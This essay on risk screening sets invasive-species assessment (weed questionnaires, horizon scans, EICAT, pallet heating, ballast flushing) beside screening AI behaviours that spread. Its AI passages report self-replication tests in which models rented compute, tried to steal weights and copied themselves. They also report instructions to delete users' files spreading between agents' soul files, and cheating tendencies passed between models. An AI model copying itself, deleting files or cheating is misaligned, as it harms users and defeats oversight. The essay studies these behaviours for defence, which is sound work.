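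Lonsdale lists several faults in how researchers have tested screening systems, most of which would be unacceptable in a trial of a medical test. The person who scores a plant often already knows that it is a weed, which may affect the answers. Researchers drop species they can't find enough information about, although a screen would be most useful for these. They also tend to describe plants as they grow in the invaded country, where they may be larger and more fertile than they are at home among their natural enemies. A real assessor can only use information about the plant at home. And a species that counts as harmless today may be in a long lag before it spreads. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*, which describes a later American questionnaire, tried to deal with this by counting a plant as harmless only if Californians had grown it for at least 30 years with no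 record of escape. Thirty years is a sensible minimum, but some trees take longer to spread.

Another problem is that weeds made up 77% of the 370 species in the original test but are rare at a real border. If a screen caught 90% of the weeds and wrongly rejected 30% of the harmless plants, 91% of the plants it rejected from a sample like that would be weeds. At a real border, most of the plants it rejected would be harmless.

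### Why most rejected plants are harmless

The base rate is the share of all candidates that are harmful. A rough rule in ecology is that about a tenth of imported species get loose, a tenth of those establish, and a tenth of the established ones become pests, so about one import in a thousand becomes a pest. Plants that people import on purpose become pests more often, because gardeners and farmers look after them. Smith estimates that 2% to 5.6% of deliberate plant introductions to Australia become weeds.

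In *When to ignore advice* (1999), Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune worked out what this means for screening. Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, 20 of which would become invaders, and the screen catches 90% of the invaders. The table shows what happens if it also rejects 10% or 30% of the harmless plants.

| | 10% of harmless plants rejected | 30% of harmless plants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders rejected | 18 | 18 |
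| Harmless plants rejected | 98 | 294 |
| **Share of rejections that are correct** | **16%** | **6%** |
| Invaders accepted | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless plants accepted | 882 | 686 |
| **Share of accepted plants that are invaders** | **0.23%** | **0.29%** |

Both columns are realistic. In Gordon's sample of 100 recent imports, fewer than 10% failed, while nearly 30% either failed or needed further evaluation. So the left-hand column shows roughly what happens if the plants needing further evaluation are eventually let in, and the right-hand column shows what happens if they never are. In Smith's own example, the screen correctly classifies 85% of weeds and 85% of non-weeds, and 17 of the 164 plants it rejects are weeds.

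The questionnaire has a large benefit even though it rejects between five and sixteen harmless plants for every invader. The last row of the table shows that screening cuts the share of invaders among the plants that come in from 2% to under 0.3%. A screen can classify most invaders and most harmless plants correctly and still be wrong about most of the plants it rejects. Lonsdale points out that this removes much of the apparent conflict between ecologists who call invasions unpredictable and those who report accurate screening systems.

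A rejection is also more reliable for some scores than for others. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, by Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, converts scores into probabilities, correcting for the excess of weeds in the original sample. With a likely base rate of about 2%, this kind of calculation gives a plant that scores 1 roughly a 2% chance of being a weed, and a plant that scores 5 about 6%. The probability rises steeply at higher scores. These estimates are very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows the base rate well. For a score of 5, the range runs from zero to 26%.

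### When rejection pays

Whether a screen with so many false alarms is worth having depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *L* be the average net loss from admitting an invader, and *B* the average net benefit from admitting a harmless plant. If a share *p* of the rejected plants are invaders, admitting one of them at random would bring an expected gain of

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

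Rejection pays when this is negative, which happens when

*L*/*B* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The right-hand side is the number of harmless plants rejected for each invader rejected. It is 98/18, or about 5, in the first column of the table and 294/18, or about 16, in the second. So rejection is worthwhile if an invader's harm is more than about 5 times a harmless plant's benefit in the first case, or about 16 times in the second.

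Screening also stops being useful if *L*/*B* is too high. In the second column, the accepted plants include 686 harmless ones and two invaders, so the country would do better to ban all new plants if *L*/*B* were above 343. In the first column the limit is 441. A screen is therefore useful over a wide range of *L*/*B*. A country should let every new plant in if the ratio is below that range and ban them all if it is above.

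A rough calculation suggests that Australian plants fall in that range or above it. Smith reports that weed control cost Australian farming more than A$3.3 billion a year in the late 1990s, and that about half of the country's 2,200 naturalised plants were on some list of weeds. That comes to around A$3 million a year for each listed weed. At a ratio of 16, rejection would pay unless the average harmless newcomer was worth more than about A$190,000 a year. The cost per weed would be higher if it included damage to nature. But the calculation also assumes that a new weed is as widespread as an old one, which overstates the cost for the first few decades.

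Many harmless newcomers have little value. Smith describes an earlier study by Lonsdale of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as cattle fodder. Fewer than 1% became useful without also causing weed problems, 13% became weeds, and 96% had no use. If those figures are typical of pasture plants, the case for a strict screen hardly depends on its accuracy, because a wrongly rejected plant would usually have been of little use.

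Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, did the calculation in more detail for the Australian programme and found that screening brought a net gain even after taking the base-rate objection into account. An economic analysis cited in the *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* found that the programme paid for itself within ten years and would save up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years. The savings accumulate because a widespread weed costs money every year. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* describes a similar result for animals, with an estimated net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 for each reptile or amphibian species screened before import to the United States.

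Keller and colleagues used a base rate of 5.4%, according to O'Donnell's *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*. That is near the top of Smith's range, and it makes screening look better. With the less favourable error rates in the table, raising the base rate from 2% to 5.4% would lower the break-even ratio from 16 to about 6. At 2%, weeds would therefore have to be nearly three times as costly, relative to the benefits of harmless plants, for screening to be worthwhile.

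Hulme (2012), the best-known sceptic, argues in *Weed risk assessment* that such assessments are usually too inaccurate for events as rare as invasions, even after allowing for costs and benefits, and that experts who score plants are prone to bias. He suspects that improved questionnaires may still predict no better than a plant's history of invasion and how well the climate suits it. He would put more money into finding and managing new weeds after they arrive, because plants are easy to survey and often take years to start spreading.

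Keller and colleagues seem to have the stronger economic argument. The break-even ratios are low compared with what weeds cost, and Caley and colleagues found the questionnaire's cut-offs consistent with a high expected cost of letting a weed in by mistake. But Keller and colleagues compare screening with no screening, whereas Hulme asks whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Screening could have a net benefit and still be a worse use of the money. Hulme's point about history and climate fits the pine results, and it is a bigger problem for AI than for plants, because an importer can usually find out how a plant has behaved in other countries, while a new model has no such record on the day of its release.

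### What a test for AI would measure

Developers have one large advantage over plant inspectors. Inspectors have to use a shrub's traits to predict whether it will spread, because nobody can wait thirty years to find out. A group of AI agents can exchange thousands of messages in an afternoon, so testers can release a behaviour in a closed environment and count how many agents adopt it.

Some of the tests published so far measure whether a model could copy itself. In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) divided this into 86 tasks, which cover getting money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best models of early 2025 could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. Pan, Dai and colleagues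 (2025) tested 32 AI systems more directly and reported that 11 copied themselves. Today's models are much stronger than any of these.

Replication tests matter for containing a model that tries to escape, but they reveal little about how behaviours spread between models. A model might fail every task in *RepliBench* and still pick up a cheating trick from other models.

Susceptibility tests come closer. They expose a clean system to a behaviour and check whether the system adopts it. Wu and colleagues did this by handing models another agent's harmful work in progress. A full test would also check whether the newly affected system passes the behaviour on. The chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues is the best example so far.

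Results like these could go into a simple estimate of the reproduction number, the average number of new adopters that each adopter produces. If *a* is the chance that a clean agent adopts the behaviour when it meets an adopter, and *c* is the number of clean agents that an adopter meets, then

*R* = *a* × *c*,

and the behaviour dies out if *R* stays below 1. In the chain experiment, *a* was 55% when the instruction sat in an agent's soul file and 17% when it sat in an ordinary file. In the first case, spread would need an average of only 1.8 meetings per adopter, and in the second about 5.9. If each adopter met four clean agents, *R* would be 2.2 with soul files and 0.7 without them. The same model and the same text would produce an outbreak in one company's system and fizzle out in another's.

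This is AI's equivalent of the questions about climate match. Reporting only that a model is susceptible would be about as useful as reporting that a plant grows well in warm places. Testers would also need to report which files the agents could edit, how many other agents they could reach, and how long their memories lasted. The formula simplifies by assuming that all meetings are alike and that an agent's chance of adoption doesn't rise when several neighbours have already adopted. If agents pool what they find, a small test may also miss a threshold that a larger population would cross, as Crawley and Tanaka's model showed.

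Screening AI behaviours needs separate scores for spread and harm. The Australian questionnaire adds points for toxicity to points for wind-borne seeds, so a nuisance that spreads fast can get the same total as a poisonous plant that spreads slowly. A combined score is tolerable for a decision about a single plant, but it would be confusing for AI, because the idea that AI systems should care about whales can spread as readily as an instruction to delete a user's files. A developer would want to know which of the two a test had found.

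### What could replace a history elsewhere

One substitute comes from the questionnaire, which asks whether a plant has weedy relatives. Weber and colleagues found this to be among the five most useful questions. A new model's relatives would be earlier models from the same developer, or others that started from the same weights. There is some reason to expect related models to share habits. OpenAI's GPT models kept their habit of mentioning goblins through several versions, and hidden traits pass most readily between models with the same starting weights.

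But the behaviour of a model's relatives can be a poor guide to its own, and so can its record. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, two Claude models reacted differently to the same instructions, and GPT-5.4 resisted one kind of text but not another. These results suggest that a model that passes a test for one behaviour may still fail a test for another. Suspecting a whole family also puts its harmless members at a disadvantage, as it has with imported grasses.

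A limited release could create a record where none exists. The Australian procedure allows something similar, since officials who are undecided about a plant can grow it under observation before ruling on it. Smith had doubts about this stage because it is slow and expensive, and because growing a possible weed in the country is itself risky. For AI it would be quicker and cheaper. A developer could run a model among a few hundred agents for some weeks, with no outside connections, and look for habits that spread. The developer could also end the trial at will, but only if it hadn't published the weights, so open-weight models would have to be tested before publication.

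Such a trial would have a fault similar to the one Lonsdale found in plant studies, where researchers had described the plants in one environment and officials had to judge them in another. Agents in a closed trial don't meet angry customers, malicious websites or other companies' agents. A trait may also stay hidden, as the preference for owls did, if no tester uses a prompt that reveals it.

Testers could instead rely on records of known behaviours. A cheating trick or an infectious text may be familiar even if the model is new, so developers could keep a shared collection of examples and expose every new model to each of them. Doctors similarly test new antibiotics against stored strains of bacteria. The collection would have to grow constantly, would be dangerous if misused, and would not help with behaviours nobody had seen before. But it would let developers compare models on the same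 material, which current tests rarely allow.

### Which error rates are unknown

Researchers can debate whether the base rate for plants is 2% or 5%, but for AI nobody has a comparable figure for any quantity in the calculation.

To measure the share of harmful behaviours that a test would miss, testers need a set of behaviours that spread and did damage, so that they can check how many the test would have caught. Pheloung and colleagues had 286 weeds. AI has only a handful of documented cases, and they differ greatly from one another. To be 95% confident that their test missed fewer than one harmful behaviour in ten, testers would need 29 cases even if the test caught every one, because a test that missed one in ten would have just under a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row.

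Regulators of genetically modified crops have met the same difficulty. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* argues that the only way to establish how reliable a risk assessment is is to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and that too few modified plants have been assessed to do this. It proposes using the questionnaire for ordinary weeds, for which decades of outcomes are available. AI developers have no older, better-tested assessment to borrow.

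The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. In laboratory tests, researchers often choose or evolve a behaviour because it spreads, and hardly anyone has checked whether behaviours that spread in the laboratory also spread outside it. The failed outbreaks on Moltbook suggest that many don't. If that one site is typical, few new behaviours spread, and most of the alarms from even a 90% accurate test would be false.

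A low base rate matters less if false alarms do little harm. Plant inspectors can mostly only admit a plant or keep it out, but an AI developer whose model fails a test can still release it with a precaution, such as a warning in its instructions or a soul file that agents can't edit. A false alarm then loses only the benefit that the precaution takes away, instead of the whole benefit of the model. If the precaution reduces that benefit by a hundredth, the break-even ratio in the harsher column of the table falls from 16 to 0.16, and it makes sense to act even on a weak test. This assumes that the precaution works as well as refusing to release the model. The evidence for that so far comes mainly from a warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only against texts that openly told agents to pass them on.

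## How are threats ranked before their effects are known?

A screening test assesses one species at a time, usually because somebody has asked to import it. But species such as hornets, or mussels on a ship's hull, can arrive without anyone asking to import them, and no agency can prepare for every species that might turn up. So biologists also rank species in advance to decide which ones deserve traps, public warnings or a ban. Some of these rankings are expert forecasts, some sort species by the harm they have already done, and some are legally binding.

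### Forecasts by experts

In horizon scanning, experts list species that have not yet established in a country and score how likely each one is to arrive, establish and do harm. The best-tested example is from Britain, where 28 specialists did this in 2013, looking ten years ahead (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species*, 2014).

They worked in five groups, each covering a category such as plants, vertebrates or marine species. Each group collected candidates from the literature and scored them from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) for arrival, establishment and impact on native wildlife. They multiplied the three scores to give a total of up to 125. They removed any species that scored below 3 on any of the three, which reduced the list from 591 to 245. The groups then met for two days and argued until they agreed on a final list.

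The assessors planned to rank every species in order but soon decided that this was impossible. They put the quagga mussel first, with the maximum score of 125, sorted the next 29 species into bands and left the rest unranked. They sometimes overrode the scores after discussion. For example, they put a seaweed called rough agar weed, which scored 100, in a lower band than the Argentine ant, which scored 75.

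Ten years later, many of the same experts checked the forecast in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026). They found that 31 of the 92 listed species had arrived by the end of 2022.

| Place on the 2013 list | Species | Arrived by end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 (24%) |

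The top ten was very accurate, but officials could learn little from the order of the species below it. The scores for arrival alone were fairly informative. Of the 46 species with the top score, "very likely", about half (22) arrived, compared with nine of the other 46.

These results probably make the forecast look better than it was. Nineteen of the 31 species had already turned up in Britain before 2013 without establishing, so further arrivals, such as escaped pet raccoons, were easy to predict. Only nine of the 31 had established by the end of 2022. Another 112 foreign species arrived that were not on the list. Most of them are probably harmless, but a quick review suggested that 24 might do damage and that another 22 were uncertain. If we count the 24, the list included 31 of 55 potentially harmful arrivals, or 56%. That falls to 40% if we also count the uncertain ones.

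Peyton and colleagues also looked for features that predicted arrival. A species that had reached Britain before had a 52% chance of arriving, compared with 23% for one that had not. Species already present in more nearby countries were also more likely to arrive. The number of pathways a species could use made no detectable difference, perhaps because heavy traffic on one route matters more than light traffic on several. The pathway data were also poor, since the team had high confidence in only 3% of the routes they assigned.

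Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, object to counting the arrival of a predicted species as a success for the forecast. People search harder for a species once it is on a list, so they are more likely to find it. Forecasts are also meant to prevent damage, and nobody has compared the damage with what would have happened without them. The best evidence that forecasts help comes from Britain's response to the yellow-legged hornet, which eats honeybees. The 2013 scan put the hornet in the top ten, officials set up an alert system, and teams kept it from establishing by destroying 109 nests between 2016 and 2023. But Britain might have prepared anyway, because the hornet had been spreading through France since 2004.

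The method also depends heavily on what species have done elsewhere. The review *Trouble on the horizon* argues that such exercises shouldn't be called "horizon scanning", because they mostly pick from species already known to be invasive in other countries. According to Peyton and colleagues, about a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no earlier history of invasion, so such a list will tend to miss them.

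### Scales of recorded harm

Threats can be ranked by documented harm alone, without forecasts. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments and conservation groups, has a standard for this, the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT). IUCN (2020) defines five levels by the worst effect a species has had on any native species anywhere. The last column of the table suggests what the levels might mean for AI and is not part of the standard.

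| Level | Evidence needed | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Concern | Researchers looked for worse growth, health or breeding in native species and found none | Testers looked for worse work by the systems that adopted the behaviour and found none |
| Minor | Individuals do worse, but their population doesn't shrink | Some adopters do worse work |
| Moderate | At least one native population shrinks | A whole service becomes less reliable |
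| Major | A native species disappears locally, but would return if the invader left | A service fails, but recovers after a clean restart |
| Massive | A native species disappears and would not return | A permanent loss, such as deleted records with no backup |

"Would return" means within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and without any new help from people. The top three levels count as harmful. Assessors check twelve ways a newcomer can do damage, such as predation, disease and interbreeding, and use the worst result. If they can't tell whether the newcomer or something else caused a decline, they assume the newcomer did.

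A species goes into a separate category, Data Deficient, if its effects haven't been studied or if it arrived too recently for them to show. This category is the most useful part of the scheme because it stops people from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. A species is classed as Minimal Concern only if researchers have looked for harm and found none.

The collapse in raccoon numbers in the Everglades would put the python at Moderate or above under EICAT. But for the python's first twenty years in Florida, when removal would have been much easier, assessors would have had to call it Data Deficient. IUCN warns that EICAT is not a risk assessment and should not be the only basis for setting priorities, because it leaves out how species arrive and much of their biology.

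Other databases fill the gaps by accepting weaker evidence. *Introducing the Global Register of Introduced and Invasive Species* describes one that treats reports that a species is widespread, abundant or spreading fast as evidence of impact. This is a reasonable guess for many plants and animals, but it would be a bad rule for AI because any popular behaviour would count as damaging, even a harmless one.

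### Prohibited and permitted lists

A prohibited list names the species that people may not import, and allows all others. A permitted list names the species that they may import, and bars all others until somebody has assessed them. Australia has in effect used a permitted list for new plants since it adopted the weed risk assessment.

Under a prohibited list, the public bears the risk of an unstudied species while scientists gather evidence, whereas under a permitted list the importer has to wait. If 2% of new plants would become weeds, a permitted list delays 49 harmless plants for every weed while officials assess them. This is a real drawback, though a temporary one if the assessments are quick.

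The European Union has a list of prohibited species that member states must act together against. Boucekkine, Ruan and Sahlin (2026), in *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management*, report that the list covered 65 animals and 49 plants after an update in 2025. A species can be added only if there is strong scientific evidence that it does harm. This rule is meant to prevent unjustified bans, but it creates what Boucekkine et al. call a "probation delay", during which the species can arrive and spread.

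Britain's experience suggests that such delays can be long. Britain has its own list of species that nobody may import, keep, breed or release. Peyton and colleagues report that only nine of the 92 species from the 2013 forecast are on it, and that six of those nine have already arrived. Listing all 92 would make little sense, because a trade ban can't stop a crab from arriving in ballast water, but a ban could have helped with the pet animals and garden plants in the forecast.

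Boucekkine and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what a delay costs. It has two neighbouring regions, each of which can block arrivals from the other and remove animals at home. Left alone, a population of size *x* grows at the rate

*r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*) × (*x* − *A*)/*K*,

where *r* sets the speed of growth, *K* is the largest population the region can support, and *A* is the critical size from the Allee effect. The rate is negative when *x* is below *A*. The authors conclude that a long probation delay can carry a species past a threshold, after which eradication is unlikely whatever governments do.

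The model doesn't fully support that conclusion. With the paper's main set of numbers (*r* = 0.5, *K* = 4, *A* = 1), a population never grows by more than about 7% of its size per unit of time, so steadily removing slightly more than that would shrink a population of any size. In the paper's simulations, governments pushed populations that started at three times the critical size back below it, as long as control was cheap. When control was expensive and the damage fairly small, a joint authority still eradicated the species, but two governments acting separately gave up, and their total costs were more than twice as high. The model therefore shows that delay can make eradication more expensive and more dependent on cooperation. It includes no data on how long the EU takes to list a species.

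### What waiting costs

Records of lags make a stronger case against waiting than the model does. Oxford ragwort, a weed, escaped from the university's botanic garden in the 1700s but, according to Peyton and colleagues, began to spread only in the mid-1900s, a lag of at least about 150 years. New transport links and ground disturbed by wartime bombing may have helped it spread. Nobody could have shown during the lag that the plant was a serious weed, because it hadn't yet begun to spread.

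Even ten years is a short test for plants. Only five of the 23 plants on the 2013 list had arrived in the wild by the end of 2022, fewer than for most other groups. Peyton and colleagues suspect that some of the other 18 are still in a lag phase.

A species' lack of visible harm in one place can also mislead people about the harm it could do elsewhere. Haubrock and colleagues describe a brown seaweed, *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, that lived in a French lagoon for 13 years without visible damage. After it was introduced again in 2015, at the Strait of Gibraltar, it spread quickly and came to dominate reefs. British experts have since put it in the top 20 of their own forecast, although the sea around Britain may be too cold for it.

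Part of a lag may be a failure to notice the species. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it there until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often a new species that isn't spreading later becomes harmful. Biologists can measure a lag only for species that eventually spread, so the records omit all the species that never did.

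### Do one in ten become harmful?

People who favour waiting can reply that most newcomers never cause trouble. Ecologists usually estimate this with the "tens rule", the rough rule mentioned earlier that a tenth of species pass each stage. British figures from Peyton and colleagues allow a partial test. Of Britain's 3,248 known non-native species, 2,016 (62%) have established, and 194 of those (just under 10%) are invasive.

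So the last step fits the rule very well, but the earlier one doesn't fit at all. The 62% is certainly too high, because many species that arrived and died out left no record. But it would take about 17,000 unrecorded failures to bring it down to a tenth.

The last step of the tens rule also fits less well when we separate kinds of organism. About 6% of non-native plants and 22% of non-native invertebrates become invasive, while in some studies the figure for vertebrates introduced to Europe and North America is over 50%. The sources may define "invasive" differently, but that is unlikely to fully explain a more than eightfold gap between plants and vertebrates. An official who applied the tens rule to an escaped mammal would badly underestimate its chance of becoming invasive.

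A single base rate for AI behaviours would probably be just as misleading. The rates for turns of phrase and methods of cheating may differ as much as those for garden flowers and raccoons, but nobody has counted enough cases of either behaviour to know.

### Ranking AI behaviours

AI developers who wait for proof of harm have much less time to act than biologists do. In the earlier example of agents with editable soul files, each adopter passed a behaviour to 2.2 others on average. From one adopter, the fifth round of spread would add about 52 new adopters and the tenth about 2,700, if enough agents remained uninfected. A group of agents could complete ten rounds in a day.

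Fortunately, developers can measure several features of a behaviour before it has done any damage:

- **Adoption rate.** The susceptibility tests described earlier measure this.
- **Pathways.** The British data suggest that a count of possible routes is a poor guide. Developers should instead measure how much traffic each route carries, which their logs already record.
- **Persistence after a reset.** Testers can clear an isolated agent's context and then its files, and see whether the behaviour comes back. One that survives both is probably in the weights.
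- **Ease of detection.** Testers can plant known examples of the behaviour and count how many a monitor finds.

The British scan did not score how hard a species would be to find or remove, and its authors acknowledge leaving out control measures. An AI ranking should include both, because developers will usually be choosing between behaviours already inside their systems.

None of these features shows how much harm a behaviour would do. Sometimes the harm is obvious from the behaviour's content, as with an instruction to delete files. Otherwise, assessors should follow EICAT and record the harm as unknown rather than give it a low score.

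As an illustration, the table ranks three behaviours from the experiments and incidents described earlier. The scores are rough judgements from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table leaves out pathways because nobody has published the traffic figures.

| Rank | Behaviour | Adoption | Persistence | Difficulty of detection | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction to delete a user's files, copied between soul files | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 60 |
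| 2 | Tendency to cheat, learned from another model's outputs | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 150 |
| 3 | Habit of mentioning goblins | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The deletion instruction scores 4 for adoption because instructions of its type were passed on in 55% of meetings. The cheating tendency scores only 2 because hidden traits pass reliably only between closely related models. But it sits in the weights and leaves no visible trace in the training data, so it gets the highest scores for persistence and difficulty of detection.

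The ranking puts harm first and uses the other scores to decide how to respond. Multiplying the scores, as the British experts did, would put cheating first, with more than twice the points of the deletion instruction, but it would not show that the two problems need different responses. The deletion instruction could destroy somebody's work today, and a short warning in the soul file would probably stop it. The cheating tendency needs a slower response, such as better tests and a check on which models supplied the training data.

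The British list has a similar case. The Argentine ant scored 5 for arrival, 3 for establishment and 5 for impact, while a freshwater crustacean called the curly haired urchin shrimp scored 5, 5 and 3. Multiplied together, both sets of scores give 75. The ant may well fail to establish but would do great damage if it succeeded, whereas the shrimp is very likely to establish and do moderate damage. An agency that mainly wants to avoid disasters should worry more about the ant, but it can't tell this from the combined scores.

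Multiplying scores also distorts the differences between them. Each step up in EICAT is supposed to represent about a tenfold increase in harm, but on a scale of 1 to 5, a move from 4 to 5 raises the product by only a quarter. Small disagreements between assessors can also produce large differences in the result. If one assessor gives a behaviour four 3s and another gives it four 4s, the products are 81 and 256.

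Some later schemes assess spread separately. *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, which reduced 329 candidates to 66 across the EU, scored it apart from arrival and establishment. Haubrock and colleagues go further and treat spread and impact as separate axes. Under their scheme, a species that has barely spread may be worth removing even if it does no visible harm, because removal is still feasible. A species that has spread widely without visible harm is a latent risk and should be contained before it reaches somewhere more vulnerable.

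Separate scores are also easier to update. Roy, Rorke and colleagues (2025) repeated the British exercise in *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* and listed 145 species. They lowered the American bullfrog's score for arrival from 5 to 4 because the EU had banned its sale, and it dropped out of the top 20. The ban was no reason to change its score for impact, because it does not affect how much a bullfrog eats once it arrives. Similarly, a company that stopped its agents from editing their soul files could lower the deletion instruction's score for adoption, but should leave its score for harm at 5.

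## How much does controlling the routes of arrival prevent?

Heating a wooden pallet enough to kill one kind of beetle larva will usually kill others too, including species that nobody has ranked or even named. So agencies try to control whole pathways as well as single species. They can treat everything that travels by a route, or inspect the traffic and stop whatever is infested. Treatment doesn't require anyone to recognise the pest, but clean goods have to be treated too. Inspection does little more than delay clean goods, but it works only if inspectors can see what they are looking for.

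### Heating wooden packaging

Many beetle larvae live inside wood for months or years, so they can cross an ocean in a pallet or a crate. In 2002 the members of the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), a treaty on plant pests, adopted a standard called ISPM 15 to stop this. Exporters must either fumigate packaging wood or heat it so that its core stays at 56°C for 30 minutes, and then stamp it. The original aim of the standard was to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests that countries try to keep out. The United States phased the rule in between September 2005 and July 2006.

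Haack, Britton and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15*, compared American records from before and after the rule. The records came from random cargo inspections, including those that found nothing. The share of consignments with wooden packaging that contained live wood-boring insects fell from 0.17–0.25% before the rule to 0.11% or 0.12% afterwards, a drop of 36–52%. The figures vary with the countries included and the date used to divide the two periods.

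Infested consignments were so rare that only one of the team's four comparisons was statistically significant, even by a lenient test. The comparison with the largest fall was based on nine infested consignments before the rule and 15 in a much larger sample after it. But the team had enough data to give at least a 95% chance of detecting a 90% fall, so the rule almost certainly didn't come close to eliminating the insects that were still arriving in 2003.

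The results were no more encouraging in a follow-up with data to 2020, *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022). The table shows its figures for the share of consignments with live borers.

| Period | All cargo | General sea cargo | From China | From Italy | From Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 (before) | 0.34% | 0.40% | 1.26% | 0.72% | 0.29% |
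| 2005–06 (phasing in) | 0.13% | 0.33% | 0.58% | 0% | 0.11% |
| 2007–09 | 0.18% | 0.41% | 1.11% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 2010–20 | 0.22% | 0.37% | 0.73% | 0.23% | 0.04% |

The infestation rate fell steadily for packaging from Mexico but hardly changed for general sea cargo. The overall rate for 2010–20 was 36% below the starting point, but container traffic into the United States grew by 68% between 2003 and 2020. If shipments with wooden packaging grew as fast, about as many infested consignments were arriving at the end of the period as at the beginning.

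This is partly because some insects survive the treatment. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers in Wood Packaging Material* reports experiments with a few survivors at 56°C and none after 30 minutes at 60°C. Kilns can also have cold pockets, and some companies stamp wood that they never treated. Inspectors have no reliable way to tell whether wood has been heated, so they have to trust the exporter's stamp. More than 98% of the packaging that entered the United States in the 2010s was stamped, as was every infested consignment from those years in the follow-up.

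The figures may also understate the rule's effect. Other countries introduced it before the United States did, so some exporters were probably already treating their wood in 2003. A survey in New Zealand in 1989–91 found borers in 4.3% of consignments, and today's American rates are more than 95% lower, according to both studies. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because another New Zealand survey found only 0.67% in 1993, long before the rule.

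A more serious problem is that the American programme records a consignment as infested whether it holds one insect or a thousand. Haack and colleagues describe a container of heavily infested pallets that could yield 1,672 emerald ash borers, Asian beetles that kill ash trees. A container with only one such pallet, treated to kill 95% of its insects, would yield about two. Both containers count as one infested consignment, but two beetles are much less likely than 1,672 to find mates and breed.

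### Flushing ballast tanks

Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s in ballast water, which ships pump out when they load cargo. In 1993 Canada and the United States began requiring inbound ships to swap their fresh ballast water for seawater. Seawater kills most freshwater animals, but new freshwater species kept turning up in the lakes.

Anthony Ricciardi explains in The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species into the Great Lakes* that the rule didn't apply to most ships, because they declared no pumpable ballast. Their "empty" tanks still held an average of 47 tonnes of water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with live animals in both. After unloading, these ships took on lake water, which mixed with what was left in the tanks, and discharged the mixture at their next port.

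Canada closed the gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008. Ships from overseas now had to flush even their nearly empty tanks with seawater, and officials inspected every one. The number of newly discovered non-native species then dropped sharply:

| Period | Ballast rule | New species found |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Exchange, with most ships exempt | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Flushing for all ships from overseas | 4 |

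In *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*, Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022) attribute the 85% fall mainly to the flushing rule. They found that changes in water temperature, shipping traffic or search effort could not explain it. Tests on board ships also showed that flushing greatly reduced the number and variety of organisms in the tanks.

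Their conclusion is convincing, but the rule may not explain the whole fall in discoveries. Ballast water was responsible for about 65% of invasions in the region after 1959. If flushing had stopped all of these and nothing else had changed, discoveries should have fallen from 26 to about nine, but they fell to four. Chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in 20. Ballast may have caused more than its usual share of invasions just before the rule, or bans on the sale of certain species may have helped. Delays in discovery probably make the rule look less effective than it was, since some of the four species may have arrived before 2006.

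The Great Lakes rule had two advantages over the packaging rule. It covered nearly every ship on the route, and officials could check compliance by measuring the salt in a ship's tanks, whereas inspectors of packaging had to find larvae or rely on a stamp.

### What inspectors miss

Live plants are the most important route for tree pests. About 69% of the damaging forest insects and diseases established in the United States probably arrived on them. Live plants are harder to treat, because heat that kills an insect may also kill the plant, so the country relies heavily on inspection.

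In the 2009 fiscal year, routine checks of 24 commonly imported kinds of plant found pests in 810 of 24,781 shipments, or 3.3%. The same inspectors examined a random sample of 996 shipments more thoroughly and found pests in 118, or 11.9%. If the thorough checks give the true rate, the routine ones caught only 28% of infested shipments. The other 72% is the leakage, the share of unwanted arrivals that inspection misses. The real leakage was probably higher, since even a thorough inspector can't see an infection that has no symptoms yet. These results are less surprising given the workload, which was about 43 million plants per inspector at the inspection stations the following year.

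Nobody could have worked out the leakage from the 810 interceptions alone. The number of interceptions depends on three things:

interceptions = infested arrivals × share inspected × chance of detection.

A port that reports 100 interceptions may have caught 100 of 110 infested shipments or 100 of 10,000. A rise in interceptions may mean that more pests are arriving or that inspectors are looking harder. In the mid-1990s, for example, American inspectors began to intercept many more longhorned beetles on wooden packaging, as officials paid more attention to such packaging after finding an outbreak in New York.

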